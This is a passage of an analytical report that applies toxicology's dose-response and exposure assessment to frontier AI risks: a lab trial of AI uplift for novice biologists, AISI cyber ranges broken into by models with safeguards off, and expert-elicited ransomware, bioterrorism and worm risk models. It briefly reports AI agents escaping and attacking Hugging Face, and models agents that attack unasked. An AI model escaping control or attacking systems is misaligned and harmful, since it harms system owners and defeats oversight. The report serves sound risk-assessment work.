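Assistance is the most natural dose for weapons, because the fear is that a model will help someone do what they otherwise could not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

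The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker gene. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

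Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been the higher one, at 7.8 percent. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

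The trial was too small because the work turned out to be harder than anyone expected. Its designers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish, and for a gap that wide, 75 people per group would have been enough. But suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent, which would matter a great deal if many people tried. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need:

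(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 people per group

The first bracket sets the significance level and the power, the second measures random variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. These tests would lower the number needed to about 340, still more than four times as many as they had. They calculated that they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

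After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent. An assessor should not multiply this ratio across the tasks in a project. Doing so for three tasks would give 2.9, but the same model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32.

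Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat but probably did not make them several times as successful. The trial can't support the stronger claim that the models gave no uplift.

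Another weakness of the trial as a dose-response study is that it compared only two doses: none and as much as people wanted. Within the AI group, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but it is weak evidence because the estimate was very imprecise and leaned toward a benefit from heavier use. Participants also chose how much to use the models, so people who were struggling may have asked more questions. A better design would randomly assign several levels of access, or several generations of models, but each added group would need hundreds of people.

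The participants' experience also shows why tokens are a bad measure of help. For the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A toxicologist would call the tokens the administered dose. Nobody measured the dose that matters, which is the correct advice a novice understood and could act on.

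The dose also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so someone who asked for help in the final week could be using a different model than at the start. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI.

Even a much larger trial of assistance couldn't produce a curve relating assistance to deaths, because the person who gets a model's help with a weapon is not the intended victim. Benzene differs because the worker who breathes it is the one who gets leukemia.

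### The computing spent on an attempt

Of the possible doses, computing effort has units most like those of a chemical dose. Attackers and testers can both measure it in tokens or in dollars spent. AISI has measured how far models get with a given number of tokens on its *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps.

One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a later version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

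McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined how success changes with the number of tokens. They allowed models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 short hacking challenges and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. To check whether success was still rising at the limit, they compared performance at the full budget with performance at half of it, and expressed the difference in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted anything under one point as a plateau. All ten models were still improving at the limit on the short challenges, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. The other two leveled off, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the end of its ability, and Mythos Preview with most of the steps complete.

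This is the nearest thing to a dose-response relationship that exists for a catastrophic AI hazard, but the method partly guarantees that the curve rises. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run no credit until it succeeded and full credit from then on, so the curve can flatten but never fall. A toxicologist, by contrast, gives different doses to different animals and can find that fewer fall ill at the higher dose. The AI curves are still useful because they show an assessor how steeply success rises and whether it has stopped rising.

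The slope also depends heavily on the task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. An assessor therefore can't apply the curve for one kind of task to another.

The relationship holds for one model at a time, and it can change within months. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results from Zero Energy, the hardened network mentioned earlier, which has no deliberately planted way in. As Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security gives the effort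 involved:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The same result cost about 60 percent less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. If an agency had set a limit in dollars or tokens per attempt based on GPT-6 Astra, the limit would have been too loose for GPT-6.2 Astra, as if benzene had become two and a half times as potent between inspections. The medians also give one point on each model's dose-response curve. About half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had succeeded by the time they cost $168, and about half of GPT-6 Astra's by $429. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but even that rate would leave very little doubt about what it can do under these conditions.

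The conditions favored the models. Besides leaving out human defenders, AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity authority, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so it's hard to say whether the test overstates or understates what the models could do against real networks.

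For intrusion, an assessor can use tokens or dollars as the dose if the response is a successful break-in and the model version is fixed. This is useful because a cost of $168 means that attackers don't have to be rich to try. But a successful break-in is not a measure of harm. Success in Zero Energy meant recovering a scrambled form of one administrator's password. An intruder with such access may disrupt a company's work for an afternoon or shut down a hospital.

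### Hours of personal use

Most discussion of frontier hazards concerns sudden disasters. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with toxic substances, argues for more attention to harms that build up slowly through repeated exposure. It gives the example of a hiring system that keeps ranking certain candidates slightly lower. No single ranking seems harmful by itself, but over the years the effect may be as serious as an outright rejection.

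Loneliness among chatbot users would match the chemical case even more closely, if chatbot use causes it. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not show that it does, because loneliness may instead lead people to use chatbots more.

Researchers can avoid that problem by randomly assigning people different daily limits on chatbot use and measuring their loneliness before and after. They could not run a comparable experiment for a weapon. With chatbots, the person who receives the dose is also the person who may be harmed, so the assessor doesn't have to guess an attacker's intentions. The outcomes are common enough to count in a study of realistic size. And since people already use chatbots for anything from minutes to hours a day, the study can cover the doses that matter instead of extrapolating to them.

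Hours are an imperfect unit of dose. An hour of help with a spreadsheet is a different exposure from an hour with a simulated romantic partner, and a developer can change a chatbot's personality overnight. An assessor would need to record the kind of use and the chatbot's version as well as the time, much as an industrial hygienist records both concentration and duration. With those additions, dose-response assessment works for chatbot use in nearly its original form, but the AI harms it suits best are those least likely to kill large numbers of people.

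### Extrapolating upward

Toxicologists extrapolate down from high doses, where harm is visible, to lower doses, where it is rarer. To assess the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI, assessors have to extrapolate up, from existing models to stronger ones and from past break-ins to unprecedented disasters.

Extrapolating from a tested dose to a lower one leaves limited room for error, even with five competing curves, because the risk is known at both ends. A chemical causes no extra cancer at zero dose, and the risk at the tested dose has been measured. As long as a larger dose is never safer than a smaller one, the risk at any dose in between lies between those two values. An assessor who extrapolates upward has a known value at only one end. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but the damage from a successful attack has no comparable limit.

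Upward extrapolations from AISI's time horizons diverge quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate gives an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold increase. The next two models AISI tested exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't present its curve as a forecast, and these differences are a good reason not to use it as one.

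Expert predictions have also erred in both directions. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial to finish the core tasks, but about 5 percent did. AISI's researchers spent five months building Zero Energy, and both Astra models solved it the first time they were tested. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Anews, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours*, 2026). Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an assessor can't correct for expert error by always adjusting in the same direction.

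An assessor can test a new AI model as soon as it exists, so deciding whether to release it doesn't require extrapolating its capability from older models. Toxicologists lack this advantage because no laboratory can observe a cancer risk of one in a million. More testing won't close the remaining gap between what the model does in a test and how much harm would follow in the world.

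## From test scores to an estimate of harm

No one has measured how many extra break-ins or epidemics result from AI models with a given test score, so assessors have started to ask specialists. The assessors write down the steps by which someone could use AI to cause a particular harm and estimate each step for a world without AI. Then they ask the specialists how each estimate would change if an AI model could pass a certain test. Multiplying the revised estimates gives an expected amount of harm. These amounts look like a dose-response curve when plotted against the test results, but each one is based on judgment.

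Risk analysts call this way of collecting probabilities *expert elicitation*, and the nuclear power industry has long used it where there have been too few accidents to estimate probabilities from.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published one of the most detailed versions in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

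1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining every type of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. The team keeps a few that are plausible, have happened often and seem likely to get easier with AI.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability is itself a chain of stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them.
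3. Estimate every factor without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and a specialist's review. This gives the baseline risk.
4. Pick a benchmark for each factor, ideally one whose tasks resemble what the attacker has to do.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a given task were the hardest one on the benchmark that an AI could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. Asking about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives five points on a curve.
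6. Combine the answers by random sampling, which gives a range of possible losses as well as an average.

The underlying formula is short:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Calculating it once without AI and once with it, and subtracting, gives the marginal risk.

The fifth step takes the most work. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, lead the discussion and challenge weak arguments.

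Murray and colleagues also tested whether a specialist reviewing the baseline estimates would notice bad ones. They gave him twelve probabilities, including three for which they had falsified both the number and the reasons, and he objected to all three. The experiment had only one participant, but it suggests that the review can catch large errors in a field the reviewer knows well. It provides little evidence about the fifth step, where the experts have no known values to compare their answers with.

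### A ransomware gang and a midsize company

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a major state. In its most detailed case, a ransomware gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks companies that have 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through an unpatched flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private.

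Even the number of such gangs is a guess built from other guesses. The team started with about 200 ransomware gangs of this size:

200 × 40% that go after companies this large × 40% that both steal and encrypt data × 29% that get in through software flaws ≈ 9

They rounded this to 10 and gave a plausible range of 1 to 40. For the attempts each gang makes in a year, the time an attack takes suggested a ceiling of 150, while past cases suggested 350. They settled on 200. An attempt has to get through nine stages at which it can fail, and the best guesses for these stages multiply to a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the company about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery and lost business. The baseline is therefore:

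10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The team could partly check this figure. If all ransomware attackers earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging for the baseline, but it doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds. Errors in the number of attempts and in their success rate could also be cancelling each other out.

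For those estimates, the team considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay outsiders to report them, and the AI has to find, exploit or fix each one. The team rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI grade the answers. Such benchmarks are easy to find. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes a similar use of linked probabilities to support decisions about cyber risk, catalogs one with over 2,000 multiple-choice questions, for example.

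Two benchmarks can't cover a whole attack. Neither measures much that is relevant to negotiating a ransom, for example. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for that stage because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and how well a gang encrypts the data may affect whether the victim pays. They acknowledge that both benchmarks are probably of little help in estimating the size of a ransom, and that they had no benchmark for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. They also concede that one benchmark isn't enough for a factor that depends on a complex capability. Using two would multiply the work, because experts would have to estimate the factor for every combination of scores.

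### Nine people and five simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Each expert had to make 50 estimates (ten factors with five tasks each) and give a range and a reason for every one, so the panel covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

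The two panels can be compared on ransomware, where they mostly agreed about probabilities. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. The panels disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, and in some cases the increase in total risk calculated from the human panel's estimates was more than ten times that from the simulated panel's.

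The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however difficult. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the simulated panel). Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps together the answers of an expert who is pessimistic about every factor.

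Multiplying the best guesses would overstate the chance of a successful attack. For an AI that can solve the hardest tasks the team used from both benchmarks, the simulated panel's best guesses for the nine stages multiply to 14 percent, while the sampled results cluster around 4.4 percent. The best guesses tend to lie near the top of their ranges. For getting into the network, for example, the most likely value is 77 percent, but the range runs from 25 to 92 percent. With nine stages, at least one is likely to fall well below its best guess.

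Here are the simulated panel's annual losses from this one scenario:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves the hardest tasks on both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Moving from the weaker AI to the stronger one roughly doubles the most likely loss. But for the weaker AI alone, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. An assessor who wants to know whether the extra harm is large or small will learn more from narrowing these ranges than from measuring the AI's score more precisely. (The $103 million looks almost identical to the baseline of $102 million, but that doesn't mean AI adds nothing. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, so the two can't be compared.)

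The human panel's results are even more skewed. Their average is above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the expected harm.

The row for October 2025 is also out of date. It assumes an AI that solves 55 percent of Cybench, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Since Mythos Preview and the Astra models have taken over networks that earlier models could not, the stronger AI is probably closer to present models.

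### Which factor matters most

The simulated panel's best guesses show where the increase comes from, even though they can't be multiplied into a reliable total:

| Factor | Without AI | With the stronger AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 17.7 | 1.77 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 77% | 1.28 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 60% | 1.20 |
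| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 82% | 1.18 |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 71% | 1.09 |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 84% | 1.05 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $761,000 | 1.17 |

No single stage of the attack improves by more than 28 percent. Together, though, the five stages in the table roughly double the chance of success:

1.28 × 1.20 × 1.18 × 1.09 × 1.05 ≈ 2.1

An evaluator who tested only one of these skills would find a modest effect and miss the larger one. The success rate at each stage also cannot exceed 100 percent. Gangs already encrypt the data 80 percent of the time, so even a perfect AI could raise that factor by only a quarter. The number of gangs has no such limit, and it changes more than any other factor in the table.

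It is also one of the hardest to support with a benchmark. The simulated experts' reasons differ on what keeps people out of this business. If the obstacle is technical skill, AI could bring in many new gangs, but if it is money, criminal contacts and the ability to run a team, a model with a better score on BountyBench would make little difference. Interviews with convicted gang members might show which obstacle matters, but more hacking tests can't.

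The pattern differs outside ransomware, and Murray and colleagues found no factor that dominates across all nine scenarios. AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of them and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction is a product of the method, because the experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's and so excluded some of the very high losses that had raised the baseline average.

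### An epidemic started by one person

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, has used shorter chains to study two harms that could be far worse than ransomware. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The author concludes that if a study of the operational side of an attack also found a significant effect, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. He puts this at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

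The number of deaths depends heavily on how bad the epidemic would be. If the 10,000 are the deaths that AI adds, then:

0.6% − 0.1% = 0.5% per year

10,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2 million deaths in an average epidemic

Halving the assumed size of the epidemic would halve the expected deaths without any change in what AI can do. Very few epidemics of this kind have occurred, so the author combined historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of broadly similar events. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar middle values, with wide uncertainty. Federal analysts have faced the same lack of cases in their bioterrorism assessments, which this report covers under methods for hazards that have no dose.

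The trigger is the most useful part of the study because it is testable. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to testing it, and slightly fewer novices completed the core tasks with AI than without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 7 in favor of the AI group, which excludes a 10-point gain from AI. The mid-2025 models therefore probably didn't meet the trigger for novices working alone, especially since making a whole pathogen is harder than the tasks in the trial. The result doesn't apply to the much stronger models that developers have released since.

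### Worms that destroy data

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines worms that encrypt or destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, could have done more damage if it had not contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours.

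Both worms depended on what Halstead and Righetti call an *elite exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw in widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control, and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. Within two months attackers had used them in both worms.

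That leak is more useful to an assessor than another round of opinions, because it is the closest these studies come to observing what happens when a capability spreads. It suddenly made the hardest part of building a worm available to anyone, and very damaging worms soon followed. This supports the claim that exploits were the bottleneck, but it doesn't show how many people would release a worm if AI could write the exploit for them. States have carried out the major attacks of recent years, and their reasons may differ from a lone hacker's.

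Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in waves of 17 to 21 respondents between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which a study finds that AI lets 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, build an elite exploit in three months. In the second world, anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards.

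The median estimate of the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled between the two worlds. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti also used a step-by-step model of how willing and able different attackers are to estimate the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents disagreed strongly about whether states would release such worms and about how capable mid-level attackers are.

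The median respondent also thought that keeping the AI behind a company's safeguards would reduce the risk, and so would giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. Opinions differed widely on how much either precaution would help. The headline figures describe a release without either precaution, so an assessor should not apply them unchanged to a model that a company keeps on its own servers and monitors.

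### Checking the estimates

The strongest argument for estimating harm in numbers is that a number can turn out to be wrong. Almost any outcome is compatible with a developer's claim that AI "significantly" increases cybercrime. But if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't change, its builders have to find out which estimate was wrong. Numbers also make disagreements specific. By comparing estimates, two experts who both call worms a serious threat may discover that they disagree only about what states would do, and researchers can then study that question.

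Most of the checking so far compares one set of opinions with another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this can't rule out that both are wrong. The opinions are also not fully independent. The respondents in the worm survey had read an early version of the report before answering, and the reviewers of the bioterrorism study were assessing its author's own reasoning, so their similar answers may partly reflect what they had just read. The five simulated specialists are one AI model with five sets of instructions, so their closer agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right.

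Few of the predictions have been tested against outcomes, and those that have did poorly. Forecasters expected far more novices to succeed in the laboratory trial than did. In the worm survey, they seem to have underestimated AI instead. The median expert thought AI would reach the elite-exploit trigger in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Claude Mythos has since proved far better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They don't think the trigger has been met, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that such a version would meet it.

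Assessors can't check an estimate of a rare catastrophe's probability by waiting to see whether it happens. If the annual probability of a terrorist epidemic is 0.1 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 99 percent. If it is 0.6 percent, the chance is still 94 percent, so a decade without one would give an assessor almost no evidence about which estimate was right.

Individual steps are easier to check. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before trials that compare people with and without AI. They also suggest looking for changes in real attacks. They say one of their ransomware models predicts a rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and that security companies should be able to detect it. But the simulated panel estimated a rise from about 200 to 250 attempts a year, which would be hard to detect because the team's range without AI is 75 to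 500. Trials are more promising because the researchers control who has access to AI.

### Harms that nobody listed

A risk model contains only the paths that its builders thought of. Engineers often add a small probability, called a leak term, for causes they have left out. Murray and colleagues know that they haven't listed every path, but they set the leak term to zero for simplicity, so their calculation includes no risk from unlisted paths.

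All nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios begin with people who decide to attack someone, but the attackers in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 were escaped AI agents. The omission is not a mistake, because SaferAI set out to study misuse. But an agency that treated the sum of the nine scenarios as the total cyber risk of AI would have left out an event that occurred within eight months. Murray and colleagues think the method can be extended to loss of control, though they note that such a scenario has no ordinary baseline without AI.

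They defend their focus on familiar attacks by arguing that new kinds will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of the number of attacks but is less convincing for the total damage, since one unprecedented attack could do more damage than many ordinary ones, and the method already tends to underestimate extreme losses. Experts find such losses hard to judge, and Murray and colleagues recommend modeling them separately.

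Another partial remedy is to ask respondents for the total directly. Halstead and Righetti did this alongside their step-by-step model, so that respondents could allow for paths the model lacked. But people can only allow for paths they can at least vaguely imagine, and a direct estimate lacks the detail that makes a risk model easy to criticize.

Other simplifications raise the estimates. SaferAI's cyber models assume that criminals have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. Because some assumptions raise the estimates and others lower them, an assessor can't treat the estimates as a worst case or as a minimum.

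Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They defend the method by arguing that developers already make such judgments when they decide that a test score calls for certain safeguards, but without writing down how much harm they expect or how much the safeguards prevent. They add that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop reliable methods. The first argument justifies building these risk models now. The second is less reassuring, because those industries could learn from the failures of reactors and aircraft that stayed in service for years, while the AI in SaferAI's "current" estimates was out of date within a year.

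## Exposure assessment: who can reach the capability and who can be harmed

In an exposure assessment, the analyst estimates who can use the model, under what restrictions, and who could be harmed as a result, instead of assuming, as SaferAI does, that criminals have unrestricted access.

The National Research Council's committee wanted assessors to describe the amount, route and timing of exposure to a chemical, the size and nature of the exposed population, and the uncertainty in each estimate. Assessors start with the concentration that people encounter and also look for unusually vulnerable groups, such as pregnant women and the very old. They can use the results to predict how much a control would help. The committee accepted rough estimates for a new chemical that nobody has measured in the real world.

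The closest equivalent to concentration for a frontier model is what it can do for a given user with its safeguards and tools in place. The committee pointed out that people breathe far more of a solvent in a small, poorly ventilated room than outdoors. Similarly, a model can do more for a user when it has a command line and an internet connection than when it can only chat. Duration corresponds to how much computing a user can use and how long that version of the model stays available.

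The table below has a row for each way people can reach a model. The entries describe computer intrusion in late 2026, and an analyst would replace them with numbers wherever she could get them.

| Access route | Number and type of users | Safeguards | Connected tools | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Subscribers and businesses; the developer can count accounts | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Whatever the user connects | Anyone whose systems a user or an agent can reach |
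| Restricted access | Vetted defenders, in the thousands | Vetting, terms of use, monitoring; fewer refusals | Code and settings of the networks they protect | Everyone who depends on those networks |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone; nobody has a count | Only those the user chooses to keep | Whatever the user connects | Same as for a public service |
| Use inside the developer | Staff and outside testing partners | Often off during tests, which rely on containment | Code execution, sometimes the internet | Outside organizations, if containment fails |

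Each row needs its own method. The committee found the same with chemicals, because a model of how a pollutant moves through air is of little use for groundwater.

### Two populations

In a tire plant, an inspector can count one group, the workers, and measure the air around them. Exposure is harder to assess when a factory's emissions reach its neighbors, but an assessor can still estimate it from the emission rate if she knows how the chemical spreads and breaks down. AI hazards differ from airborne chemicals because an attacker or an AI agent often chooses who is harmed.

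The analyst therefore has to estimate two populations: those who could do harm with the model, and those whom they could harm. The number of users is a poor guide to the first, as two invented examples show:

Public service: 100 million users × 1 in 1,000,000 who want to attack × 10% who get past the safeguards = 10 attackers

Downloadable model: 50,000 users × 1 in 1,000 who want to attack × 100% = 50 attackers

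The downloadable model has one two-thousandth of the users and five times as many attackers. Nobody knows the real share of users who are attackers, but attackers have reason to prefer the route with the fewest safeguards, so an analyst shouldn't assume the share is the same for every route.

Counting malicious people also leaves out agents that attack without anyone asking them to. A fuller estimate has two terms:

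harmful attempts = (malicious users × attempts each × share that get past the safeguards) + (agent runs with outside access × share that attack unasked)

The number of people at risk is a separate estimate again, and it can be enormous even when the number of attempts is one.

### The public service

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, starting with customers in its security program, Daybreak. Users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and customers of Amazon's cloud service would get access next, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An analyst can infer from the plan names what kinds of users to expect, but she still needs the number of accounts and a rough estimate of how many run Astra as an agent.

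She also needs to know which capability they get. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). AISI ran its tests with the cyber classifiers switched off, so the results apply to an ordinary subscriber only if he finds a way past the safeguards. For this route, she needs tests of the version on sale, with its safeguards on.

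Early customers are a poor sample of later ones. Security professionals who use Astra in its first week may behave very differently from millions of later subscribers. The committee raised the same problem for workplaces, where assessors often measure exposure at one firm and apply the result to the whole industry.

### Restricted access

Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full access to Astra's cyber functions include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI planned to give Daybreak Blue users access next. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) announced two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue supports common defensive work with the company's main models, while Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive work.

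OpenAI has published only round figures for the size of these programs. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Later in the year, OpenAI wrote of thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations in connection with Daybreak. The number of organizations seems to have grown quickly, but "thousands" of people could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and none of the published figures is specific to Astra.

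The figures also undercount the people the models reach. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security companies that build the restricted models into their own products and services. Counting each of these companies as one user leaves out their customers.

Vetting should lower the share of users who mean harm. OpenAI also forbids trusted users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without authorization. But those terms won't deter someone who has stolen a trusted user's account, and trusted users often work on important networks. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities free credits and Daybreak access. Their teams used them to review code and system configurations and to develop and confirm fixes without interrupting water service. The only users in such a case may be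 a few dozen engineers, but everyone who drinks the water is at risk if a mistake or a stolen account disrupts the system. The same work also removes flaws that attackers using any other access route could have exploited, so the analyst should count it as a control.

### Downloadable weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Other developers publish theirs, and these *open-weight* models have trailed the closed ones in capability by months.

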